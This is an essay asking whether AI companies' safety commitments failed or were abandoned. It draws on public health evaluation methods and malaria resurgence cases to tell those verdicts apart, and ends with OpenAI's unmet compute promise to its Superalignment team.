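# Did AI Safety Commitments Fail, or Were They Abandoned?

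## What it means for a safety commitment to fail or be abandoned

An AI safety commitment is a public promise, usually from a company that builds advanced AI models, to do something that should make those models less dangerous. Companies have promised to pay for safety research, to test models before release and publish the results, and to halt development if a model proves too dangerous to handle. Most of these promises are voluntary, and many have not lasted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, grades nine developers.

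A safety commitment may lapse because the work did not do what its backers hoped, or because they stopped supporting it. These can look alike from outside, because either way the programme ends with little to show.

Suppose a company promises a new safety team 100 units of computing power but gives it only 8 over the next year. The company then closes the team and tells reporters that the work produced little. Even if that is true, nobody has found out what the team would have produced with all 100 units. This example is invented, but OpenAI made a promise of this kind to its Superalignment team in 2023.

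### The measure and the commitment

A measure is an action that should reduce a risk, in this example the research programme. A commitment exists to keep a measure in place. Here it is the promise of 100 units, along with any budget rules or contracts that supported it. The sponsor is whoever supplies the money, authority or political backing, in this case the company's leadership.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, uses "commitment" more strictly. In its sense, an actor makes a commitment only by binding itself, so that going back on its word becomes impossible or carries a penalty. The invented company did not bind itself, and it lost some goodwill at most. In AI policy the word also covers loose promises, so it helps to ask what a company would lose by breaking each one.

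A commitment to a measure can fail even when the measure works. The Body Project, for example, is an evidence-based programme in which college peer educators help to prevent eating disorders. In *Predictors of the sustainability for an evidence-based eating disorder prevention program*, 60% of the participating colleges did not continue it after the initial, supported phase. Their decisions to stop do not invalidate the earlier evidence that the programme helps.

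Conversely, a company can keep a commitment that achieves nothing. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on how organisations' policies relate to their conduct, distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, and argues that the second has become more common and more serious. Applied to AI, this suggests that broken promises are not the whole problem, because a company could run every test it promised without becoming any safer.

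### The possible verdicts

Six verdicts cover most of what can happen to a promised measure. The examples in the table all use the invented company.

| Verdict | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure failure | The company carried out the measure as promised, and the risk did not fall | The team gets all 100 units and its methods make no model safer |
| Non-delivery | The company carried out little or nothing of what it promised | The team gets 8 units |
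| Withdrawal | The sponsor stopped supporting the measure for reasons other than evidence that it did not work | A new chief executive moves the hardware to product work |
| Replacement | One measure ended and another took over the same function | The team closes and a larger group takes on its research |
| Open revision | The company changed the promise and said exactly what it changed | A dated notice cuts the promise from 100 units to 40 |
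| Quiet abandonment | The sponsor withdrew without announcement or explanation | The figure vanishes from the company's website and the staff drift to other jobs |

Measure failure is the hardest of these to establish, because a measure has to be carried out properly before anyone can tell whether it works. Health researchers face the same problem when a programme that worked in trials disappoints somewhere new. *Adoption, reach, and implementation of a cancer education intervention*, a study of programmes in African American churches, separates "intervention failure", where the programme is ineffective in the new setting, from "implementation failure", where people deploy a good programme incorrectly or weakly. The team with 8 units is at best a case of weak deployment.

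Non-delivery can be easy to spot when a company fails to publish a document. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a key safety report, and critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Often, though, outsiders cannot tell how much a company delivered. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on their pledges and gave a zero wherever they found no adequate public documentation. They point out that a company might have kept its word and published nothing, so a zero could mean either non-delivery or secrecy.

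The end of a programme is poor evidence that it failed, because programmes are commonly withdrawn for other reasons. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, DeLeon (1982) listed three rationales for ending public programmes: saving money, inefficiency in the programme, and political ideology. Ideology appeared to matter most. The paper is old and concerns government, so it cannot show how often AI companies drop commitments for similar reasons.

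A safety team or document counts as replaced if somebody still performs its function, whatever the new team or document is called. Zhu (2026) applied this test in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI companies rewrite their published safety rules. Before recording a promise as removed, Zhu looked for it in the company's companion documents. Zhu classified promises that survived only there, or in a non-binding section, as "relocated" instead.

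To help distinguish open revision from quiet abandonment, Zhu also checked in the same study whether companies disclosed changes to their commitments. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. These accounts failed to identify 30% of the material changes at all, and the share of silent changes rises to 64% if vague mentions also count as silence. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). Carelessness alone would not explain that difference, since a careless record-keeper should miss strengthenings about as often as weakenings. These figures call for some caution because an AI system did the first round of coding and no human coded independently of Zhu. A silent edit also doesn't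 establish quiet abandonment, because the company may continue the practice after removing the sentence.

Several verdicts can apply at once. The hypothetical company failed to deliver and, if it closed the team to free up hardware, also withdrew. If it removed the promise from its website without announcing the change, the withdrawal was quiet. If a colleague's group took over half of the research, there was also partial replacement. A sponsor may even withdraw from a failing measure without ever having looked at the results. A withdrawal can also be a bad decision when the company fully announces and explains it. The example cannot support a finding of measure failure, because the team never had the promised resources. Public health evaluators have developed tests for choosing between such verdicts, and malaria control is the best-documented case.

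### Who sponsors AI safety, and what they promise

Inside a company, the sponsor may be a single executive who controls the hardware budget, or the leadership as a whole. Outside it, the sponsors are governments and private funders. Losing one of them is foreseeable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of current AI governance, points out that no external mechanism takes over when a company's internal safety governance fails or key people leave, as happened at OpenAI in 2024. Competition adds pressure because safety work costs money that a rival can save by doing less of it.

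A promise can also remain on paper after losing its political backing. The Biden administration collected voluntary commitments from AI companies and issued an executive order on AI. The order was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments. The administration that had undertaken to remind companies of them is no longer in office.

The promises come in five main kinds, and outsiders can check some of them far more easily than others.

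Promises of resources, such as money or computing power, have the advantage of specifying an amount, but usually only the company can see whether it has provided that amount.

Promises about teams are vaguer. The commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 included "empowering trust and safety teams", wording that a company can satisfy in many ways, some of them trivial.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and responding when they reach dangerous capability levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these frameworks rest on "if-then" commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor it in real time. The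 condition may go unmet for years, and the company can rewrite it before any model meets it.

Pause commitments go further, because the company promises to stop developing or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Many contain an escape clause that lets the company relax its promise under stated conditions, usually a competitor's conduct. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, which is much weaker than promising to stop. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called the endorsement startling given how rarely the labs agree.

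Pledges to governments may include any of the other four kinds. They differ in being made to an audience that could in principle enforce them, though it mostly has not. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) reported that six companies had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" covering internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported on the Future of Life Institute's findings, had suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

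### Is durability part of effectiveness?

There is a serious objection to separating failure from withdrawal at all. It runs as follows.

1. A safety measure is worth having only for the risk it removes over the whole period in which the risk exists.
2. It removes risk only while somebody runs it.
3. How long somebody runs it depends on features its designers choose, such as its cost and how far it gets in the way of selling products.
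4. So a measure that cannot keep its sponsor is badly designed, just as a measure that does nothing when run is badly designed.

If this is right, a commitment has failed whenever its sponsor withdraws, and there is no point in classifying cases as failed or abandoned. Researchers who study health programmes have made similar claims. Chambers, Glasgow and Stange (2013), in *The dynamic sustainability framework*, write that putting a programme into practice is "meaningless without successful long-term use". *Embracing dynamic public health policy impacts in infectious diseases responses* distinguishes sustainability, a programme's likely usability over the long term, from "sustainment", which is whether people actually continued to use it.

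The first premise is sound. The second holds for tests and safeguards but not for research, since a finding stays available after the team that made it has gone. The third is too strong. Chambers and colleagues argue that durability depends on the fit between a programme, the place that runs it and the wider system of laws and markets. A designer controls only the programme. The Body Project study is consistent with this. Even the most intensive support for colleges, which included long-term planning, did not significantly raise the chance that they would continue to offer groups. The researchers suspect that this support could not address money and competing priorities, but that explanation is a guess, since few of the organisational factors they measured predicted the outcome.

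It would also be odd to count the loss of a sponsor as a defect in the measure, because a company could then make a working safeguard defective by cancelling it.

Effect and durability are separate properties that multiply. Suppose a measure would remove an amount of risk *e* each year if delivered in full, the sponsor delivers a fraction *d* of it, and it runs for *T* years. If benefits scale with delivery, which is rarely exactly true of research, the total benefit is *e* × *d* × *T*. A weak measure with *e* = 0.8, fully delivered for one year, yields 0.8, the same as a strong one with *e* = 10 that received 8% of its resources for one year. The objector is right that the total is zero if any factor is zero. But improving the total requires knowing which factor was small, because better science raises *e* without affecting *T*, while a binding contract may raise *T* but leaves *e* unchanged.

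Public health evaluators assess whether a programme works separately from whether it lasts. RE-AIM, a widely used scheme short for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance, has separate definitions and improvement questions for effectiveness and maintenance. *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (Glasgow, Harden and colleagues, 2019), a twenty-year review of the scheme, cites a depression-care programme that ten of eleven US veterans' clinics continued after the funding ended. That result shows the programme was durable, but not whether patients got better. Russell Glasgow, the review's lead author, also co-wrote the paper that calls implementation without long-term use meaningless, so one can evidently hold both views. *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* (Balayah, Stavropoulou and colleagues, 2025) also separates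 how well an organisation puts an innovation into practice from what the innovation does for patients.

The objection holds only as advice to people who design safeguards. A safeguard that would cost a company half its revenue is a poor proposal however well it works, and anyone drafting a safeguard should consider who will still be paying for it in five years.

### What depends on the verdict

After a measure failure, it makes sense to discard or redesign the measure, because more money spent on it unchanged would be wasted. After non-delivery, the measure has not yet been tested, so the case for trying again at the promised scale is about as strong as it was at the start. After a withdrawal, the measure itself may need no change, but the arrangements around it do: who controls the budget, what the consequences of backing out are, and who finds out. After a replacement, the old measure should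 be compared with its successor before anyone calls the change a loss.

Retrying a dropped programme is a realistic option. *Built to last?*, a review of why health programmes survive or end, describes a project at 49 American community mental health sites. Eighteen sites dropped it, and another eight dropped it but later brought it back. Money was among the main barriers. Someone who had taken those eight lapses as proof that the project did not work would have advised against reviving it.

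Mistaking failure for abandonment also does harm, because supporters who blame every disappointing result on a sponsor's broken promises will keep funding things that do not work. The people best placed to know what happened also have an interest in the answer. A company that has closed a team looks better if the research was not going to work, while the team's former members benefit from the view that the company gave them too few resources. Their accounts are useful, but they need checking against records of what the company delivered and when support stopped.

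## How evaluators separate failure from withdrawal, with malaria control as the example

Evaluation research studies whether social and health programmes achieve their aims. One of its basic distinctions, between two causes of disappointing results, comes from the sociologist Edward Suchman. In his model, a programme changes an intermediate process, and that process changes the outcome people care about. Suchman (1969), in *Evaluating Educational Programs*, used the example of an obesity clinic that tries to make patients lose weight in the hope of preventing heart disease. If patients attend but stay the same weight, that is "program failure". If they lose weight but have as many heart attacks as before, that is "theory failure".

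The evaluation scholar Carol Weiss later summarised Suchman's distinction in slightly different terms, in a 1997 chapter that Rogers (2007) revisited in *Theory-Based Evaluation*. Weiss used "implementation failure" much as the cancer education study did, and "theory failure" when staff carried out the intended activities without getting the desired effects. A clinic that ran every session but helped nobody lose weight would be a "program failure" in the 1969 wording and a "theory failure" in Weiss's. Weiss's wording suits promises better because evaluators who use it check whether people did what they said they would do before checking whether it helped.

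Weiss also wanted evaluators to split programmes into much smaller steps. *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (Weiss, 1995) describes a job-training scheme that works only if young people hear about it, sign up, attend and learn, and if employers then hire them. An evaluator who tracks each step can see which one failed. The local unemployment rate alone doesn't show this, and it may stay flat simply because the scheme reached too few people to change it.

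Evaluators call it a Type III error to conclude that a programme does not work when nobody carried it out as intended. The name extends the statistician's Type I error (seeing an effect that isn't there) and Type II error (missing one that is). To avoid the error, evaluators measure implementation fidelity, which is how closely the delivered programme matches the design. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) breaks fidelity down into content, coverage, frequency and duration. It cites a residential programme for adolescents with drug problems where staff, according to their own log of hours, spent only about half the required time on the prescribed activities.

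### How much a null result tells you

Clinical trials raise a simpler version of the same problem, because some patients never take the treatment they are assigned. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, whether or not they took their pills. A per-protocol analysis compares only the patients who followed instructions.

Intention-to-treat analysis keeps the fairness of random assignment and shows what happens when doctors prescribe the drug to real people, but it understates what the drug does for those who take it. Per-protocol analysis is meant to correct this, but it can overstate the drug's effect because patients who take every pill tend to look after themselves in other ways too, and many would have done well on the placebo. Safety promises raise a similar choice. Judging a promise by everything the sponsor announced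 mixes the quality of the measure with the sponsor's reliability, while counting only the places where the sponsor delivered in full favours the best-run sites, which might have been safer anyway.

The earlier formula for total benefit, cut down to a single year, connects the two:

observed effect = share delivered × effect if fully delivered

Suppose a district has about 1,000 malaria cases in a normal year, and the count stays within 200 of that in 19 years out of 20. Spraying every house with insecticide would prevent 600 cases. A team that sprays 8% of the houses should then prevent 48, too few to distinguish from normal variation.

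If the count is exactly 1,000, the result is null, but the spraying that took place could still have prevented up to 200 cases in what would otherwise have been a bad year. Dividing 200 by the share of planned spraying that was delivered gives the largest effect of the full program that is consistent with this result.

| Houses sprayed | Cases prevented if the measure works | Largest full effect a null result leaves open |
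|---|---|---|
| 8% | 48 | 2,500, more than all the cases in the district |
| 50% | 300 | 400 |
| 100% | 600 | 200 |

At 8% delivery, the null result doesn't rule out any level of effectiveness, because even a measure that would prevent all 1,000 cases if delivered in full would prevent only 80. At 50% delivery, the same result is strong evidence against the claim that full spraying prevents 600 cases.

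The formula's assumption that half the delivery brings half the benefit is often wrong. Some programmes do nothing without certain components, which Carroll and colleagues call essential. They argue that a programme can tolerate local changes as long as it keeps these components. Infectious diseases have thresholds. If each malaria case leads to three more, spraying that halves transmission still leaves each case leading to one and a half, so the disease persists. Cutting transmission by more than two-thirds can make it die out. Research may have thresholds too, since some experiments can't run without a minimum amount of computing power. In all these cases, a null result at low delivery is even weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

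The formula can also err in the other direction. If the team sprays the worst-affected villages first, the first 8% of houses might bring a third of the benefit, so a null result would be real evidence against spraying. Anyone who uses the formula to defend a programme should be able to say in which direction it is likely to err for that programme.

### Why malaria came back

Malaria control is a good test of these ideas because its tools are proven to work and the date a sponsor withdrew is often public. Control does not usually change the conditions that let malaria spread, so when spraying stops, the disease tends to climb back towards a level set by the local mosquitoes, environment and living conditions.

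Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, tried to find every documented resurgence of the disease. They searched medical databases in August 2011, followed up reference lists and screened 927 records. They counted a resurgence when malaria rose for longer than a single year or season in a place where control efforts had earlier reduced it. They found 208 reports describing 75 resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Two reviewers then independently categorized every cause suggested for each resurgence.

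Weakened control programmes were a suggested cause of 68 of the 75 resurgences (91%). Conditions that made malaria spread more easily, such as migration or new irrigation, were suggested for 44 (59%), and resistance to drugs or insecticides for 24 (32%). The figures add up to more than 100% because most resurgences had several suggested causes. Lack of money was the most common single explanation, given for about half of the resurgences (37 in the review's text, 39 in its abstract). Drug resistance was suggested for 15 and insecticide resistance for 14. Resistance is the closest thing in these data to a failure of the control measures themselves, because resistant mosquitoes survive even when sprayers do their job properly.

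India is an example of malaria returning after a loss of funding. The US aid agency USAID supplied the insecticide DDT for an eradication programme at the end of the 1950s. Annual cases, estimated at 100 million early in the century, fell to about 100,000 by 1965. When the American commitment ended, India could not make or buy enough DDT and fell more than 30% short in 1965–66. By 1976 there were 6 million cases a year. Mosquitoes in India had also become widely resistant to DDT, but Cohen and colleagues do not treat this as a main cause of the resurgence, because DDT still partly worked and other insecticides were available.

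The 91% figure is based on what people wrote about the causes, and the review did not check whether they were right. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes (16%) came with any in-depth analysis. Of those 45, 27 concerned weakened programmes and 3 concerned technical problems such as resistance. Weakened programmes therefore still rank above technical problems when the less-supported claims are excluded, though the sample is much smaller. Cohen and colleagues add that the writers' own positions may have shaped their explanations, since staff of a national malaria programme, for example, may be slow to blame their own programme.

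The researchers' choice of events also limits what the 91% can mean. They included only resurgences that followed successful control, so the data leave out measures that never worked and places where a programme weakened but malaria stayed low. The review therefore cannot show how often malaria measures fail, or how likely a funding cut is to bring the disease back. It does support the narrower claim that where control had worked and malaria then returned, observers blamed faltering programmes far more often than tools that had stopped working.

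Better causal evidence comes from places where control stopped for reasons unrelated to its results. An experimental project in Garki, Nigeria, cut the share of people infected from about 50% to below 5%. When the intervention ended, the share rose rapidly to about 50% again. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (2022) cites a more recent case from Uganda, where malaria surged after a successful spraying programme stopped and came back under control when spraying resumed. A chance change in the weather could explain one rise or one fall, but to explain both in Uganda, the weather would have had to change when spraying stopped and again when it resumed.

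In 2025 donors cut international health funding on a scale and at a speed that the Global Fund, a major financier of malaria programmes, called unprecedented in *Progress Against the World's Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026). The Fund had feared dramatic reversals, but the evidence so far is mixed. Cullinan (2026), in *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria*, reported that the programmes it supports had maintained their progress. Malawi recorded about 1.8 million malaria cases in the first half of 2026, down from 2.4 million a year earlier, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). The head of the country's malaria programme credited nationwide distributions of mosquito nets in 2024 and 2025. Nets keep working for some years after funding ends, so lower case counts in 2026 don't show that the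 cuts were harmless.

Malaria cases in southern Africa as a whole have risen over the past two years. Jaishree Raman's analysis in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) treats climate change and funding cuts as joint threats. Regional totals can't show how much of the rise is due to each, so it is too early to add 2025 to the list of resurgences caused by funding cuts.

### Seven tests

Seven tests follow from this, and they apply to an AI company's promises as well as to spraying. Each compares the evidence an evaluator would expect if the measure had failed with the evidence they would expect if it had worked but a sponsor had withdrawn.

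| Test | Points towards measure failure | Points towards withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The sponsor delivered in full and still got no result | Delivery dropped before results worsened |
| Results while in force | The risk did not fall | The risk fell |
| Timing of the lapse | Support ended soon after bad results | Support ended with a budget cut, a change of leader or the end of a grant |
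| Stated against documented reasons | Records from the time show doubts about results | Records from the time show other motives, whatever the announcement said |
| Replacement | A different method took over the same job | Nobody took over the job |
| What happened afterwards | The risk stayed where it was | The risk rose, and fell again if the measure resumed |
| Comparison with those who kept the measure | They did no better | They did better |

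Cohen and colleagues describe a case from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, that shows why the order of events matters. An American-led campaign began there in the 1940s, and admissions to the public hospital fell by about 95% between 1945 and 1947. The sponsors then decided that the programme cost too much and cut its budget by 80% in 1948. In 1950 an assessment concluded that the control measures no longer had any effect on transmission. Because the sponsors had removed most of the money two years earlier, the poor result points to withdrawal, but someone who read only the assessment would conclude that the measures had failed.

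Sponsors' stated reasons for ending a programme can be misleading, but occasionally they are enough to show whether it failed or was withdrawn. A spraying programme in Zanzibar cut the share of people infected with malaria from 76% in 1957 to under 5% in 1967. The island's leader, Sheikh Karume, then suspended it, saying he believed Africans were "malaria-proof", a reason unrelated to the results of the spraying. By 1973 the share infected on the island of Unguja was 54%.

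Evaluators need a separate test for replacement because official bodies often end by turning into something else. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coded 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. They separated "termination", where nothing replaces a body, from "succession", where a new body takes on similar problems or clients. Successions made up 38% of the changes in commerce policy in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s, so an evaluator who counted every closure as a loss would have badly misread the 1940s. Finding a successor does not show why the old body closed, because a sponsor may replace a body that works with a cheaper one.

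A malaria control measure is harder to evaluate if malaria stays low after the measure ends than if it resurges. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* points out that malaria need not return if control has substantially reduced transmission, or if access to diagnosis and treatment has greatly improved and lasts. In such places the measure worked well enough that ending it caused little harm, but the risk would also stay low if the measure had been useless. Evaluators have to use results from when the measure was in force to tell these explanations apart.

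Comparing withdrawn programmes with programmes that continued is the strongest test when the two groups are alike, but they seldom are. Cohen and colleagues note that an earlier study identified 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, and that only four of these were among the 75 resurgences. Taiwan stayed free of malaria despite a high potential for transmission and an earlier reliance on donors. This shows that a poor country can keep its gains, but governments that sustain a malaria programme for decades are probably more capable in other ways too.

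### Updating the odds between two verdicts

The tests rarely all support the same explanation, and betting odds are a convenient way to combine them. In a hypothetical spraying programme that has lost its donor, suppose there are only two possible explanations: the spraying worked but was withdrawn, or the spraying itself failed. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of withdrawal against failure by how often that evidence would appear after a withdrawal, divided by how often it would appear after a failure.

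An evaluator starts out thinking failure is twice as likely as withdrawal, so the odds of withdrawal are 1 to 2. The evaluator then looks at three pieces of evidence.

1. Cases halved while the spraying ran. The evaluator would expect this in 80% of withdrawals and 20% of failures, since a run of dry years can also cut malaria. The factor is 4, and the odds become 2 to 1.
2. Cases climbed in the two years after spraying stopped. The evaluator would expect this in 75% of withdrawals and 25% of failures. The factor is 3, and the odds become 6 to 1.
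3. A memo turns up in which the donor's staff, writing before the decision, reported that the insecticide no longer killed mosquitoes. The evaluator would expect such a memo in 10% of withdrawals and 50% of failures. The factor is one fifth, and the odds fall to 6 to 5.

The probability of withdrawal ends up at about 55%. One internal document offset most of the evidence from two sets of health statistics, so such documents are worth looking for.

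Multiplying the factors is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the verdict, and here they may not be. If dry years caused the fall in cases, the return of the rain would cause the rise. Failed programmes that show a fall would then often show a rise as well, perhaps 50% of the time instead of 25%. The second factor drops from 3 to 1.5, the final odds become 3 to 5, and failure becomes the more likely verdict. In any real evaluation the percentages are judgements, so an evaluator should write them down and check whether reasonable changes to them reverse the verdict.

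### Where the tests mislead

Sponsors tend to leave programmes they think are failing, so a withdrawal often follows poor results that it did not cause. In the 1980s USAID ended a malaria project in Zanzibar with about $1 million still unspent, because people saw the project as a failure. The timing and motive suggest that the measure itself failed, but on the island of Pemba the malaria rate rose from 23.2% in 1989 to over 60% in 1994. Malaria should not have risen this much after the end of a project that was achieving nothing, unless something else was driving it up at the same time.

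Factors other than the control programme often affect whether malaria returns. Sugar plantations in Swaziland brought in workers from Mozambique, many of them potentially infected, just as farming was making the area more suitable for mosquitoes. In Kenya's western highlands, researchers disagree about whether warmer weather or resistance to the drug chloroquine did more to raise malaria in the 1990s. *Understanding malaria resurgence in the Amhara Region, northwestern Ethiopia* (2026) reports interviews with experts, health workers and residents, whose explanations for malaria's return included ecological change, fragile health services, conflict and COVID-19. The paper treats these explanations as hypotheses, and interviews alone can't establish much more than that. Identifying the cause is harder for AI because the models themselves change every few months, so a safeguard may do exactly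 what it did last year while the risk around it grows.

Success can also make a programme look unnecessary. In 1969 only 1.7% of the blood slides that Thailand's programme tested were positive for malaria. Foreign donors phased out their support the following year, and within six years the figure was 8.0%. Sri Lanka had 17 cases in 1963, after years of spraying. It stopped spraying in 1964, when it moved to the next phase of its eradication plan. Surveillance was weak at the time, and people were moving around more for mining and farming. In 1969 it had 538,000 cases. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, in which a programme that works makes the disease less visible and so puts its own funding at risk. A low level of harm therefore cannot show by itself that a measure is unnecessary, because nobody can observe how much harm would occur without the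 measure while it is running.

The delivery formula is also open to abuse. Supporters can always answer a bad result by claiming that the measure was never properly tried, because nobody delivers anything perfectly. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976) objected to this early on in *Evaluation Research*. They argued that if a programme does not influence the process it was meant to influence, it is not enough to blame the programme without questioning its theory.

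One of their examples is a Florida scheme to coordinate care for patients leaving mental hospitals. In the county with the scheme, 71.9% of patients received services from community agencies, compared with 91.7% in a similar county without it. More of the scheme's patients also went back to hospital (46.9% against 38.5%). The study tested the designers' assumption that coordination would bring services to patients. But because many patients never got the services, a supporter could fairly say that it did not test whether services keep people out of hospital.

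Difficulty in delivering a measure can therefore be evidence about the measure itself. In the western Kenyan highlands, three rounds of spraying cut malaria to between 0.5% and 2.0% of the population, but spraying cost as much as the district's health budget. The local government took over the bill in 1957 and ended the programme. The plan to have the district pay failed even though the insecticide worked. A single failure to deliver a measure may be due more to the sponsor than to the measure, but if ten sponsors fail in a row, the measure's supporters need to explain why the next one would succeed.

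The best protection is to fix the terms beforehand. Weiss warned that theories of how a programme works may be too loose to test unless the people proposing them state what they are not assuming as well as what they are. Supporters of a safety promise should likewise say at the outset how much of it must be delivered for a fair test, and what result would change their minds. If a research team says in advance that 50 units of computing power would be enough, it has a good case for blaming a null result on a shortage if it received 8 units, but not if it received 60.

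### How attention rises and falls

Sponsors also lose interest for reasons that have little to do with any particular programme. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), the classic account, describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in American public life.

1. A serious problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events cause sudden alarm, along with great confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
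3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the present arrangements.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and a newer issue takes its place.
5. The problem enters a long period of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs did not think every problem goes through this cycle. The problems likely to do so hurt a minority of people, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not stay exciting. In Thailand and Sri Lanka, support for malaria control fell after the problem had shrunk, whereas in Downs's cycle attention moves on while the problem is "still largely unresolved". Under the timing test, then, fading attention is a plausible cause if support falls while the risk is still high and nobody has reported bad results.

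Downs based the cycle on observation rather than measurement. Peters and Hogwood tested it against their record of changes to federal organisations and found that almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Two-thirds of all the changes in environmental policy came in the 1970s. After the peak, activity did not fall back to its earlier level. In the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s and had markedly more activity after the peak than before it, the average increase was 66%. These figures are counts of reorganisations, however, and an office can go through several while its budget shrinks.

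Downs similarly expected that institutions created during the period of enthusiasm would "almost always persist", often with some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency set up for the US government's War on Poverty in the 1960s. It still existed in 1972, and many of its programmes had done well, but they had far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have required. So when attention fades, delivery may suffer first while the agency stays open.

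## OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its Superalignment research team on 5 July 2023. The team's job was to work out how to align superintelligence, which means getting AI much smarter than any human to do what people intend. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people ten months into a four-year programme.

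OpenAI stated its promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in different words. It first wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". ("Compute" is computing power, mostly specialised chips.) It later gave the amount as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" and the purpose as solving the problem of aligning superintelligence. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

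The team needed computing power because it planned to have AI do most of its research. Companies currently align models largely by having people rate the models' answers, which stops working once the answers are too complex for people to judge. The team therefore aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

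The announcement divided the work on the first automated researcher into three parts.

1. Find a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. AI systems would help to judge other AI systems, and the team would study how training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.
2. Check the result, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
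3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical challenges. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success. It also said what success would require, including evidence that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety, but it set no comparable standard for its promise of computing power.

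### What 20% could mean

Computing power is a rate, so a promise to share it needs a schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one source said that nobody ever told the team the schedule. It could have been 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in the first year and doubled it every year. The growth rate is invented, but it shows how much the readings differ.

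| Reading of the promise | Units in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Share of OpenAI's capacity in year 1 | Share in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 stock, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 2.5% |
| A fifth of that stock once, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 0.6% |
| A fifth of that stock once, mostly in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1% | 2.1% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20% | 20% |

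The last reading would give the team 300 units over four years, fifteen times as much as either of the two above it. The words "to date" rule it out, because they limit the pledge to computing power secured by July 2023, but the mistake was easy to make. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of "the compute power it has secured over the next four years". "Secured" is also vague, since it could cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

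It is also unclear who was supposed to get the computing power, because one wording ties it to the new team's effort and the other to the problem. OpenAI added that it expected "many teams to contribute". In July 2024 five US senators asked the company, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV reported. On 1 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

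That is broader than either wording from 2023. The original announcement described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If the existing work counts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep. Altman's post gave no figure for the computing power any safety team had received.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The team had an allocation in OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those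 who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

Leike gave a similar account in public after resigning. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

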